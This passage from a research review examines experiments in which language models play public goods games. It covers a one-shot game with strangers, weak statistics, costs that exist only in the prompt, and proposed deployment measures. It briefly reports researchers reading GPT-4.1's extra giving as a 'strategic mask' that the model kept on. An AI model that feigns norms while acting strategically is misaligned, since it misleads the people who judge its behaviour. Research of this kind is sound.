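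### A last decision among strangers

After the ten rounds, each model played a one-shot game with strangers. It had 10 tokens, and its prompt kept only a summary of the beliefs it had formed. Models that had played with fixed cooperators did not give significantly more than the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had been complying with the situation in the earlier rounds rather than following a norm they had adopted.

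Only the text of the summary could carry over, so the test measures how much a short note about past partners affects a decision about new ones. A thoughtful person might also give less to strangers in a one-off game, and a conditional cooperator with no information about the new group has little basis for deciding how much to give.

The finding of no effect is also statistically weak. The analysis uses DeepSeek-V3 as its reference and allows effects to differ between models and conditions, so the reported effect of fixed cooperators probably describes only DeepSeek-V3 in one condition, with three games at each level. Hu and colleagues found one exception, in which GPT-4.1 gave about 2 tokens more after playing with two fixed cooperators in groups where everyone's contributions were public. They interpret this as a strategic mask that the model kept on, but with so many combinations to test,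 it could also be chance.

The best predictor of the final decision was which model was playing. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 tokens, Gemini gave much more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. GPT-4.1 had been the most generous of the three at the start of the ten rounds, so this is evidence for stable differences between models only within a given type of game. Dong and colleagues found that behaviour in the public goods game often failed to carry over from one story to another, even when the payoffs were unchanged.

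### Costs that are only described

No model in these experiments loses anything by contributing, because the tokens exist only in the prompt. A model may respond to the description of a loss without treating it as a loss. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports an accidental example. The prompt described a shared stock that overuse would destroy, but the program never let the stock collapse and always granted requests in full. The Claude agents held back anyway, and some became insolvent as a result. They responded to the described dilemma and ignored the only real constraint, their own survival. The paper calls this result suggestive and not a test.

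Roya News' *AI systems acting as agents successfully complete real financial transactions among themselves* (2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which agents bought and sold real goods for real money. They were bargaining, where each side expects to gain from a deal, and had no shared pool. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, AI Digest follows agents that raised money for charity, but warns that such a field experiment cannot neatly isolate differences between models.

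A more useful record would come from deployed agents that each spend their own user's budget and can put some of it towards something all the users need, such as a shared test suite. It would show how much each agent paid, how many others shared the benefit, and whether the agents could see who had paid. The same models could then play a public goods game with a matching return and group size. If the models that contributed most in the game also paid the most in deployment, across several such settings, the game would have predicted contributions made with users' money.
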